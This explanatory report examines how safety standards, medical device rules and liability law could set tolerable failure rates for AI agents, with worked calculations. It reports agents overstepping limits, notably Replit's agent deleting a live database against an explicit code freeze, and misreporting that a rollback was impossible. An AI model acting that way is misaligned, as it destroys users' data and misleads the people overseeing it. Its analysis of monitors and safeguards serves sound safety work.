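# Acceptable failure rates for AI agents: what safety standards, consumer law and tort law imply

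## What a residual failure rate is and why AI agents have one

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that uses tools to take actions such as sending email, moving money, editing files or operating a browser, often over many steps and without a person checking each one. Agents sometimes make harmful mistakes, and no known method prevents all of them. The residual failure rate is how often these mistakes still happen with every safeguard in place. Engineers and courts dealt with such rates for brakes, pacemakers and aircraft controls long before AI agents existed. In functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective control systems, a system can be considered safe and still carry some risk. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines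 safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where what counts as tolerable depends on the context and the state of the art.

In a well-documented failure around 18 July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's live database. The agent writes, tests and publishes programs that users describe in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with it and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change without permission. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and Lemkin had warned the agent against changes eleven times in capital letters.

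The agent then generated messages stating that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). On 20 July the agent broke a freeze again, seconds after Lemkin posted that no freeze could be enforced on such a platform.

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Fortune (2025) also reported the agent's explanation that it had panicked at empty query results. That explanation deserves little weight because it is output from the same system that had just been wrong about the rollback. A better explanation is that Replit at the time kept development and live data in a single database that the agent could write to, so one bad command during testing could destroy real records.

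Replit's main remedy was to separate the development and production databases. Under its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes to table structure still pass from development to production when the user approves them and publishes. SaaStr pointed out that the announced changes did not seem to enforce a code freeze. The agent can therefore no longer change live data directly, but it may be about as likely as before to disregard an instruction.

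### Actions, dangerous failures and safeguards

The deletion was an action, meaning a single tool call that changes something outside the model. Reading a file does not count, nor does drafting an email that nobody has sent. A bad draft wastes a minute of its reader's time, but a payment may be impossible to recover. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in an isolated test environment as reversible. These categories are rough, since Lemkin's deleted data was recovered because a backup existed, but they identify the tool calls worth counting.

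IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, separates safe failures from dangerous ones. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* illustrates the difference with a shutdown valve. The failure is safe if the valve closes when it doesn't need to, because production stops but nobody is at risk, and dangerous if the valve stays open in an emergency. Similarly, an agent fails safely when it gives up halfway through a booking and dangerously when it pays for the wrong flight. A dangerous failure only has to be capable of causing the harm in question, so the Replit deletion counts even though the data survived. The standard's definition of harm fits agents less well, because it covers injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment, while an agent with access to email and a bank account can also lose someone's money or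 disclose their secrets.

The importance of a task is a poor guide to how badly it can go wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent given a clerical task also deleted a year of lecture notes.

A safeguard is anything outside the model that stops or limits harm, such as a confirmation step, a spending limit or an undo period. The residual failure rate is therefore a property of the model and its safeguards together. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) draws on an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When an external program checked each plan and sent the errors back to GPT-4 for revision, 88 of 100 ended up valid. The failure rate was 60% for the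 model alone and 12% for the model with the external checker. GPT-4 was a much worse checker than the program, accepting 38 of 45 invalid plans.

### Why the unit matters

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be excellent or dreadful, depending on what the 10,000 counts. Suppose that each action has the same probability p of a dangerous failure and that failures are independent of one another. One action goes right with probability 1 − p, and n actions in a row all go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one dangerous failure in n actions is what remains:

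1 − (1 − p)^n

If each action independently has a probability p = 1 in 10,000 of failing, an agent that takes n = 1,000 actions has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, of failing at least once. When np is small, this chance is close to np, which here is 10%.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical office user whose agent takes 20 actions per task and 40 per hour of running time, and handles five tasks a day, 250 days a year. These usage figures are illustrative and don't come from any law or standard.

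| Unit | Actions | Chance of at least one dangerous failure at p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.01% |
| One task | 20 | 0.2% |
| One hour of running | 40 | 0.4% |
| One user-year | 25,000 | 92% |
| One copy sold, in use for three years | 75,000 | 99.9% |

The maker of this agent could truthfully advertise 99.99% reliability per action, yet nine in ten customers would experience a dangerous failure within a year. With 100,000 customers, the maker should expect about 250,000 dangerous failures a year. To keep each customer's yearly chance of a dangerous failure to 1%, the chance per action, p, would have to fall to about 1 in 2.5 million.

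Counting real failures also takes care. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), this happened on the last of 11 tasks, after the first ten had gone well. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that 48,000 files were deleted in 103 seconds. This could count as one failure in 11 tasks, one in an unknown number of tool calls, or 48,218 failures in under two minutes. Counting by action is the most useful. If a single clean-up command deleted the files, it was one dangerous failure, and the number of files is a measure of its severity.

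Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also measure frequency and severity separately. They then multiply the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the product from 1 to get a safety score. They exclude this score from their overall reliability average because averaging can hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes such harm the other 1%. The safety score can also hide rare but severe violations. On their severity weights, an agent that commits a high-severity violation (weight 1.0) on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation (weight 0.25) on 4%. Few people would consider the two equally acceptable, which is a reason to set a separate limit for each level of severity.

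### Random and systematic failure

The conversion formula applies the same failure rate to every action, but real failures may cluster. Suppose that 1 user in 100 has an unusual folder layout on which the agent fails once in 100 actions, and that it never fails for anyone else. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per action. Over 1,000 actions each, however, about 1% of users would see a failure, instead of the 9.5% the formula gives. Those users would see about ten failures each if they carried on, so the total number of failures would be the same. How much failures cluster depends on why the agent fails.

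Engineers recognise two broad causes of failure. In a random hardware failure, a part degrades and fails at an unpredictable time, though the rate across many identical parts may be steady enough to measure. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design or in how people make or use the product. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, describes it as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and says that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can remove that cause. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February fails every leap year and at no other time. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that quotes the technical report ISO/TR 12489, says that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once the triggering conditions hold. Conventional software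 has no parts to wear out, so its own faults are systematic.

A language model fits neither description cleanly. It has no parts that wear out, but its output can vary between runs. The model converts its input into probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software that runs it usually picks a fragment by a weighted random draw. The same request can therefore lead to a sound command on one run and a destructive one on the next. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that AI outputs are often called probabilistic although the underlying algorithm is deterministic. That describes the arithmetic fairly, but it doesn't help a user predict which command the model will produce.

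Whether an agent fails also depends on its input. Claude Code deleted the developer's files while clearing out a test environment containing 614 folders that were actually pointers to live data. The Replit deletion followed an empty query result. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), an empirical study of agent software, found that failures frequently arise at the boundary between a model's reasoning and ordinary program logic, and both cases look like examples.

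A little notation shows how the two kinds of cause combine. Let w(x) be the share of requests of type x in real use, and q(x) the probability that the agent fails dangerously on an action for that type of request. If each request involves about the same number of actions, the overall rate per action is

p = Σ w(x) q(x)

For a worn part, q is roughly the same whatever the request. For a conventional bug, q is 1 on the inputs that trigger it and 0 on all others. For an agent, q can be any value between 0 and 1 and vary by type of request, and nobody has a complete list of the types. Engineers call the shares w(x), taken together, the operational profile. If customers start asking for different things, p changes even though the model has not.

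Rabanser and colleagues have a measure that helps to place an agent between the two extremes. They run each task several times, take the success rate s for that task, compute (2s − 1)², and average the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consider two agents that both succeed on 90% of runs. If one always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, it scores 1. If the other fails one run in ten on every task, it scores 0.64. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks to keep away from it, and users of the second cannot. (Across 15 models, the same researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.)

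Faults in a machine-learning model are harder to repair than ordinary bugs. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, the model has no written specification against which an engineer could trace a fault, and training data added to deal with one risk can interfere with the measures against another. The nearest older analogy may be a distracted employee, since ISO/TR 12489 counts human lapses from tiredness or inattention as random failures, but the analogy fails when many copies of a model are in use, because they all have the same weaknesses. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that a systematic fault replicated across supposedly independent channels can make them all fail at once. Shared weaknesses may partly explain why GPT-4 did so badly at checking its own plans, though it may simply have been a poor judge of plans.

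### Four legal uses of a failure rate

Law and contracts put failure rates to four different uses, and a rate that is good enough for one may settle nothing in another.

The first use of a failure rate is to decide whether a product may be sold. A regulator sets a maximum rate in advance, and the maker has to show that the design stays below it. Aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one such maximum. Ordinary software, including coding agents, generally doesn't need this kind of approval.

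Compensation concerns a single injury that has already happened. The failure rate may help to show whether the product was safe enough or its maker careful enough, but sometimes it hardly matters. Suppose a car model meets every condition for sale, but one car in a million leaves the factory with a cracked brake line. The model is still lawful to sell, but in Europe and the United States the maker must generally pay the person whom that one car injures, however careful the factory was. A low failure rate makes such payments rare but does not excuse the maker from any of them, although some American federal approvals block certain claims.

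A recall covers units that customers already have, so the number sold matters as much as the failure rate. The imaginary office agent would attract attention at 250,000 dangerous failures a year, while the same agent with ten users would not. For software, the remedy can be an update. Replit voluntarily promised to move existing applications to separate databases automatically, which had much the same effect as a recall repair.

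Finally, a contract can specify in advance who bears a loss. A copy of Replit's terms held by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, offers the service "as is" and caps the company's total liability at $100 or the customer's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. According to figures in The Register, Lemkin had run up more than $800 in charges by 17 July. If the same clause had applied then, and a court had enforced it, SaaStr could have recovered roughly that much, whatever the records were worth. NDTV reported that Masad offered a refund. The cap doesn't depend on how often the agent fails, but the cost of a more generous promise would. The office user in the table would experience 2.5 dangerous failures a year on average, so a maker that agreed to cover $1,000 for each would need to charge about $2,500 a year for that promise alone.

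## How IEC 61508 turns a tolerable risk into a failure target

IEC 61508 lets engineers set a maximum failure rate before a product goes into use. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) ratified the first edition's seven parts between 1998 and 2000. By then computers had taken over many protective functions, and it was almost impossible to prove their software correct. According to *An introduction to Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2002), a guide from the equipment maker MTL Instruments, software developers had tended to assume that a reliable plant would also be safe. The standard requires them to identify each risk, decide how much of it is tolerable, and build protection against the rest.

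A pressure vessel in a chemical plant is an example of what IEC 61508 calls "equipment under control". An ordinary control system keeps the vessel's pressure steady. If the pressure still climbs too high, a separate sensor, computer and valve cut off the feed. This automatic shutdown is a safety function, and the standard's failure targets apply to it, not to the vessel or its ordinary control system.

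### Setting a tolerable frequency

Engineers begin by listing hazards, or potential sources of harm, and the events that could follow from each. Here the event is a burst vessel that kills a worker. They then choose a tolerable frequency for that event. IEC 61508 doesn't supply one, but Part 5 of the current edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), lists what they should consider, including the law, regulators' guidelines, industry standards and the views of the people exposed.

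Some of the best-known guidelines come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE traces them to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. The resulting framework has three bands and now applies well beyond nuclear power. The figures below, from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, are annual risks of death for one person. The last column follows HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards.

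| Band | Workers | Public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Show for this particular case that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Follow relevant, up-to-date codes and good practice |

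ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator whose risk falls in the middle band must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator can therefore break the rule even when the risk is well below the upper limit, if it has ignored a cheap improvement. HSE limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.

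The bands describe a person's total risk, and most workers face several hazards, so IEC suggests giving each safety function a share of the total. If the plant aims for a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for its most exposed worker, and that worker faces ten hazards of similar size, each hazard is allowed 1 in 100,000 (10^-5) a year. Events that could kill many people at once often need a separate limit, because the public is especially averse to them. Agents may need a similar limit if one model update could make thousands of copies fail on the same day.

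### From the hazard to a SIL

The engineers next estimate how often the hazard would arise without the shutdown. Suppose that the control system lets the pressure climb dangerously once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. The vessel also has a mechanical relief valve, which fails to open one time in ten. With the relief valve alone, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. The shutdown has to bring that down to 10^-5, so the highest failure probability it can have is

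PFD = 10^-5 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 5 × 10^-4

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that a safety function fails dangerously when it is needed. This shutdown is allowed to fail, on average, once in 2,000 demands. The multiplication assumes that the control system, relief valve and shutdown fail independently, and that assumption is often the weakest part of such a calculation.

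IEC 61508 groups targets like this into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in frequent or continuous use, the target is instead an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

| SIL | PFD, for up to one demand a year | Risk reduction | PFH, for more frequent or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to below 10^-4 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 times | 10^-9 to below 10^-8 |
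| 3 | 10^-4 to below 10^-3 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 times | 10^-8 to below 10^-7 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to below 10^-2 | Over 100, up to 1,000 times | 10^-7 to below 10^-6 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to below 10^-1 | Over 10, up to 100 times | 10^-6 to below 10^-5 |

The PFD and risk reduction figures match those in *SIL Calculations* (2024), a presentation by The 61508 Association, an industry group. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) gives the upper limits for both modes. The shutdown's target of 5 × 10^-4 falls in SIL 3. The lowest failure target allowed for a single system is the bottom of the SIL 4 range, so a hazard that needs more protection needs another independent layer.

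The standard uses two measures because broken hardware stays broken until someone repairs it. Suppose a device breaks about once in 1,000 years and nobody notices until its annual test. If a demand comes once in 50 years, somebody will probably repair a broken device before it is needed, so the risk depends on the chance that the device is broken when a demand comes. If demands come every day, almost every breakdown leads to an accident within hours, so the risk depends on how often the device breaks.

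Safeguards on agents would often operate in high-demand mode. The imaginary office agent averages 2.5 dangerous failures a year, and each would be a demand on its safeguard. But a second language model that checks the first may not fail like a broken device, because it can miss one bad action and catch the next. In that case, the accident rate is the number of demands a year multiplied by the average chance of a miss, however often the demands come.

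A function that fails slightly less than once in 11,400 years qualifies for SIL 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, equates SIL 4 with one failure every 100,000 years, but that is roughly the strict end of the band. The paper also says that the 80–99% accuracy typical of AI models falls short of the hourly limits. This is probably right, but accuracy is measured per decision and must be converted to an hourly rate before the two can be compared. A model that makes one decision a second with 99% accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. Even if only one error in a million were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would be 3.6 × 10^-5 per hour, which is too high for SIL 1.

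### Finding hardware that meets the target

Let λ be the rate at which the shutdown equipment develops dangerous faults that stay hidden until a test, and T the time between tests. At time t after a test, the chance that such a fault is present is about λt, as long as λt is small. That chance climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is

PFDavg ≈ λT/2

With λ = 10^-7 per hour and a test every year, or 8,760 hours, PFDavg is about 4.4 × 10^-4. The shutdown meets its target, and the vessel is expected to burst about 0.9 × 10^-5 times a year. If the plant tested only every two years, PFDavg would double to 8.8 × 10^-4. That is still within the SIL 3 band, but the vessel would burst at almost twice the tolerable frequency. A buyer who asks only for "SIL 3" could therefore end up with too little protection.

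A λ of 10^-7 for the whole shutdown is demanding. In a worked example, The 61508 Association uses a λ of 2.1 × 10^-6 per hour for a shutdown valve and the parts that drive it. One such valve, tested yearly, has a PFDavg of about 9.2 × 10^-3, 18 times the target.

The usual remedy is a second valve, so that either one can stop the flow. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time t is (λt)^2, which averages (λT)^2/3 between tests. That comes to 1.1 × 10^-4, about 80 times better than one valve. In practice a single cause can disable both, such as corrosive fluid or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Engineers call this common-cause failure and represent it by the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of failures that hit all the redundant parts together. A simplified formula for two valves is

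PFDavg ≈ (1 − β)^2 (λT)^2/3 + β λT/2

With β at 10%, independent failures contribute 0.9 × 10^-4 and shared failures 9.2 × 10^-4, for a total of about 10^-3. The pair is therefore about nine times less likely to fail than a single valve; it would be about 80 times less likely if all failures were independent. A third valve would help little unless it differed from the other two. The Association's fuller formula, which allows for repair time, gives 1.05 × 10^-3.

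The Association's complete system has three pressure sensors, duplicated electronics and two valves. The Association first calculated that this equipment reduces risk by a factor of 777. After raising β for the sensors and allowing for annual tests that miss some faults, including 15% of those in the valves, it calculated a factor of 295 for the same equipment. Both results are SIL 2, and neither would be enough for the pressure vessel.

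Two instances of the same language model have the same weaknesses, so their β could be close to 1 on some kinds of request. In the block-stacking experiment, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. As a safety function, it would have had a PFD of 84%, whereas SIL 1, the lowest level, requires less than 10%.

### Why software has a SIL but no failure rate

None of these formulas has a term for software. Engineers can estimate λ for a valve by counting failures among many similar valves. But software bugs cause systematic failures, and IEC accepts that the probability of such failures cannot generally be quantified. It also warns that redundant channels of identical hardware are very effective against random failures but do little against software errors.

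The standard avoids this problem by prescribing how people must work. Developers can claim that a safety function meets its numerical target if the calculated chance of hardware failure is low enough and they have met all the requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. For software, these requirements mostly concern development methods and become stricter as the SIL rises. According to IEC's 2026 summary of Part 3, for example, the forthcoming third edition clarifies the rules on formal methods, which use mathematics to specify or check a program. It also adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work.

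"SIL 3 software" therefore means that developers followed the methods prescribed for that level, not that anyone has measured a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands. IEC describes the requirements as based on industrial experience and judgement, so the link between method and rate is an informed convention. Measuring the rate directly is seldom practical at the higher levels. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) puts the evidence needed for SIL 4 at 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single machine.

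That convention is much harder to apply to a trained model. The prescribed methods depend on tracing each requirement through the code to a test, and a trained model has no written specification.

### What the standards say about AI

A table of software techniques in the 2010 edition rates "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4, though a developer can still use such a technique after justifying it to the assessor. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that this entry covers only AI that reacts to faults in a control system, perhaps by reconfiguring it, and not AI that performs the control itself. The entry's wording supports them, but a trained model would still have to meet the general software requirements.

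ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, deals with AI directly but offers guidance and sets no requirements. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) summarises the report's two ways of classifying AI.

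One classification, by use, has six levels, from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where AI is outside the safety function and separated enough not to affect it. The other, by technology, has three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology entirely with existing functional safety standards and class II only partly, while the existing techniques do not work for class III.

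Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. Their AI uses early sensor readings to estimate the size of a leak and forecast where the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. If the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves. A bad forecast may cause an unnecessary intervention, but it cannot stop the shutdown from working. However, the forecast does not count as risk reduction in the safety calculation, even if it prevents most emergencies.

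ISO and IEC are writing a fuller set of specifications, TS 22440. According to the proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, its guidance covers both AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, a set of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development.

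The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC's 2026 summary of Part 1 shows that voting closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, which may have changed since, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II if developers also meet the additional requirements in TS 22440. It does not list class III. An undated draft scope for IEC's Part 3 also mentions class III, but its terms are unclear. According to a note in the Part 1 draft, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A maker could therefore run a language model on a SIL-rated computer, but the rating would cover only the computer.

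### Whether an agent could hold a SIL

A SIL applies to a safety function, and an agent that pays bills or edits files doesn't perform one. In the pressure vessel example, the agent would take the place of the control system. Its dangerous failures would be the demands on the safeguard, so the rate of those failures would replace the 0.2 a year at the start of the calculation. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests using measurements of how often agents take unsafe actions as evidence for a functional safety analysis.

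IEC 61508 limits how low that starting figure can be. The owner of a control system not developed to the standard cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10^-5 per hour, or about one failure in 11 years of continuous running, because lower rates belong to SIL 1 and above. Excellent test results alone would not lift this limit for an agent.

An agent could also provide the protection, for instance by watching a plant and deciding when to shut it down. Braband and Schäbe would determine the SIL for this role as they would for any other technology, by treating the system as a black box and asking what happens if it fails. They would then count the AI's errors as random failures and include them in the same failure budget as the hardware's. In the pressure vessel example, the budget is 5 × 10^-4 and the hardware uses 4.4 × 10^-4, so the AI may miss about 1 emergency in 16,000. An AI with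 99% accuracy would miss 160 times as many.

The proposal includes the AI's errors in the calculation, which the standard does not. But it needs a trustworthy error rate, and Braband and Schäbe set strict conditions for one. The training data must represent real use, and the assessor must be able to examine the model. In their worked example, a program sorts objects into two groups using one measurement. They call the example academic because it assumes that the true statistical model is known. Nobody knows the equivalent for a language model that reads arbitrary documents. Its errors also depend on the input, so an average error rate measured on ordinary requests may be a poor guide to how it performs in the rare emergency when the shutdown matters.

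A general-purpose agent is therefore probably class III today, though neither TR 5469 nor the draft third edition classifies agents by name. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, similarly argues that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

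The safeguard is a better candidate. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes that cars use a separate monitor, which checks the AI's output against formally specified rules and triggers a safe state if the output breaks them. The safety argument then rests on the monitor, which engineers can verify without understanding the AI. For an office agent, the equivalent might be a few lines of conventional code in the payment service that refuse any transfer above $500.

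Such a safeguard can only stop what its rules recognise. Suppose that it recognises a fraction c of the agent's dangerous actions, and fails to block a recognised one with probability PFD. The share that gets through is

(1 − c) + c × PFD

If c is 90% and the PFD is 10^-4, slightly more than 10% of dangerous actions get through. The code would meet the SIL 3 target for the actions it recognises, but the overall risk reduction would fall just short of SIL 1. For the overall risk reduction to reach SIL 3, the code would have to recognise more than 99.9% of dangerous actions. That is feasible for a narrow hazard such as a single transfer above $500, which the code can detect by comparing two numbers. It is much harder for "the wrong flight", because no simple rule describes what the user wanted.

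The agent must also be unable to change the safeguard. A spending limit in a settings file that the agent can edit is not independent of the agent, even if the code that reads the file is well written. Replit's separation of its databases was sounder in this respect, because it removed the agent's permission to change live data rather than relying on the agent to obey an instruction.

A confirmation step might qualify as well, because IEC 61508 allows a safety-related system to include a person who reads a display and acts on it. Clicking "approve" without reading would then count toward the failure probability, and a user who sees 40 requests an hour may do that often.

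## How medical device rules judge residual risk

Medical device rules weigh the remaining risk against the benefit, and they mostly leave the numbers to the manufacturer. The risk a patient should accept depends on what the device does for that patient. A 1% chance of death may be reasonable for a heart operation but would be absurd for a thermometer. Device makers therefore usually can't begin with a tolerable frequency of death, as the designers of the pressure vessel's shutdown did.

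The current edition of ISO 14971, the main international standard, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels" (ISO, 2019). Its process can also be used for products that are not medical devices. Its definition of harm resembles the one in IEC 61508, but ISO lists data as an example of property, so deleting a database would count as harm.

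### From a hazard to a residual risk

Consider an insulin pump whose software occasionally miscalculates a dose. The figures in this example are invented.

Senior managers first set a policy on acceptable risk, and the project team turns it into criteria for this pump. Suppose the team allows one serious injury per 10 million days of use. Another manufacturer might allow one per million. Manufacturers have some freedom to choose, but their criteria must take account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected, as van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022). The team records the criteria in the risk management plan, which makes it harder to relax them once the results are known.

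Next, the team lists the hazards that could arise in normal use, in fault conditions and through reasonably foreseeable misuse. It estimates how severe each possible harm would be and how likely. Manufacturers often split the probability in two:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. If the pump delivers a large overdose once in 100,000 days, and one overdose in 50 causes a serious injury, the probability of serious injury is P1 × P2 = 10^-5 × 0.02 = 2 × 10^-7 per day, which is twice the limit. With 10,000 users, the pump would cause about 0.7 serious injuries a year.

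Milder harms need their own estimates. If 40% of overdoses cause only temporary shakiness, the same users would have about 15 such episodes a year. Van Vroonhoven warns against assessing only the worst case, because a milder but more frequent harm can be the larger risk.

The distinction between the probability that a hazardous situation occurs (P1) and the probability that it then leads to harm (P2) also applies to agents. When Replit's agent deleted the live database, the deletion was the hazardous situation. The backup lowered P2 but did not make the agent less likely to delete the database.

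The pump exceeds its limit, so the team has to reduce the risk. ISO 14971 sets an order of preference:

1. Make the design inherently safe, for example with a cartridge too small to hold a dangerous dose.
2. Add a protective measure, such as an independent dose limiter or an alarm.
3. Give users information for safety, such as an instruction to check their blood sugar before a large dose.

If a small cartridge is impractical but a limiter stops nine overdoses in ten, P falls to 2 × 10^-8, a fifth of the limit. The team must verify that the limiter works and check that it creates no new danger, such as blocking a large dose that a patient needs.

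When a risk is still above the limit and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer can try to show that the benefits outweigh it. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon the project. The manufacturer must also weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits. For example, fifty separate risks of serious injury, each exactly at the pump's limit, would give each user about a 1 in 550 chance of serious injury each year.

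These judgements stay provisional after the device goes on sale, and the manufacturer must look for evidence that a risk is larger than estimated or that safer alternatives now exist. Estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for the pacemakers that led to litigation in the EU's highest court.

There is no universal numerical limit on acceptable residual risk, but comparison with other products partly makes up for this. BSI is a notified body, one of the organisations that assess devices under EU law. According to its *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a device that is more hazardous than the available alternatives, without a matching increase in benefit, may fall short of the state of the art. For an AI agent, the alternatives would include rival agents and doing the task by hand.

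### Whether cost can excuse a remaining risk

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), legally requires similar steps. Manufacturers must reduce risks "as far as possible", which the Regulation defines as the most they can be reduced "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must also be acceptable.

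This wording followed a long dispute over whether cost may limit risk reduction. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 referred to the ALARP principle, which takes cost into account. In 2010 the European Commission formally objected to the way the standard matched EU law. The European standards body CEN then added annexes listing seven places where the standard departed from the device directives then in force. The third departure listed in CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012) is that the directives leave no room for economic considerations, so manufacturers and notified bodies may not use cost as a reason to stop reducing a risk.

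Notified bodies and industry groups disagreed. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) cited a recital of the main directive, which called for interpreting risk reduction in light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The group also argued that reducing risk without limit could make devices unaffordable for many patients, though it agreed that manufacturers must not trade safety for business interests. The Commission did not accept the paper.

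The recital was a good argument under the directive, but the Regulation's definition favours the stricter reading, because it lets manufacturers stop reducing risk only when going further would worsen the benefit-risk ratio, and it does not mention cost. The European Union's sister regulation on diagnostic tests ties the same duty to the state of the art in medicine. BSI tells manufacturers to keep adding controls until the next one would achieve nothing or would worsen the benefit-risk ratio, and says that economic practicability does not justify unnecessary risk. Van Vroonhoven, who belonged to the group behind the 2014 paper, now interprets "reasonably practicable" as technically feasible in practice.

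Cost can still have an indirect effect, since BSI accepts that it may influence the evidence on what counts as the state of the art, which need not be the most advanced technology available. A high price probably doesn't change a device's benefit-risk ratio for a patient who receives it, though a manufacturer might argue that a device too expensive for hospitals to buy benefits nobody.

If a similar duty applied to agents, the maker could not omit backups merely because storage is expensive. It would have a better argument against asking for confirmation before every action, because constant prompts remove much of the benefit of using an agent. That argument weakens as the possible harm grows, for example when skipping a prompt saves the user ten minutes but a mistake could lose their savings.

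The Regulation has a stricter test for certain products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses. They must pose no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. This test may be a better analogy for a consumer agent than the test for a pacemaker, since neither the lenses nor the agent offers a medical benefit to weigh against the risk.

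There was also disagreement about whether warnings reduce risk. Under CEN's annex, manufacturers may not claim any risk reduction from information they give to users. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group would count an instruction that helps a user avoid a hazard, but not a disclosure of the risk that remains. The Regulation lists safety information as the last kind of control and separately requires disclosure. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't count as reducing risk on either view, even the Group's, because it doesn't tell the user what to do. The Group's view might give some credit to an instruction to back up a folder before an agent cleans it, if the maker can show that people follow it.

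### What to assume about software failure

IEC 62304 is the standard for developing medical device software. Its original 2006 edition dealt with unknown failure rates by requiring manufacturers to assume a 100% probability for any departure from the software's specification that could cause a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, points out that this rule, taken literally, would make the risk from standalone software unacceptable in most cases. In the pump example, P1 would become 1 and P would rise to 0.02 per day, 200,000 times the limit.

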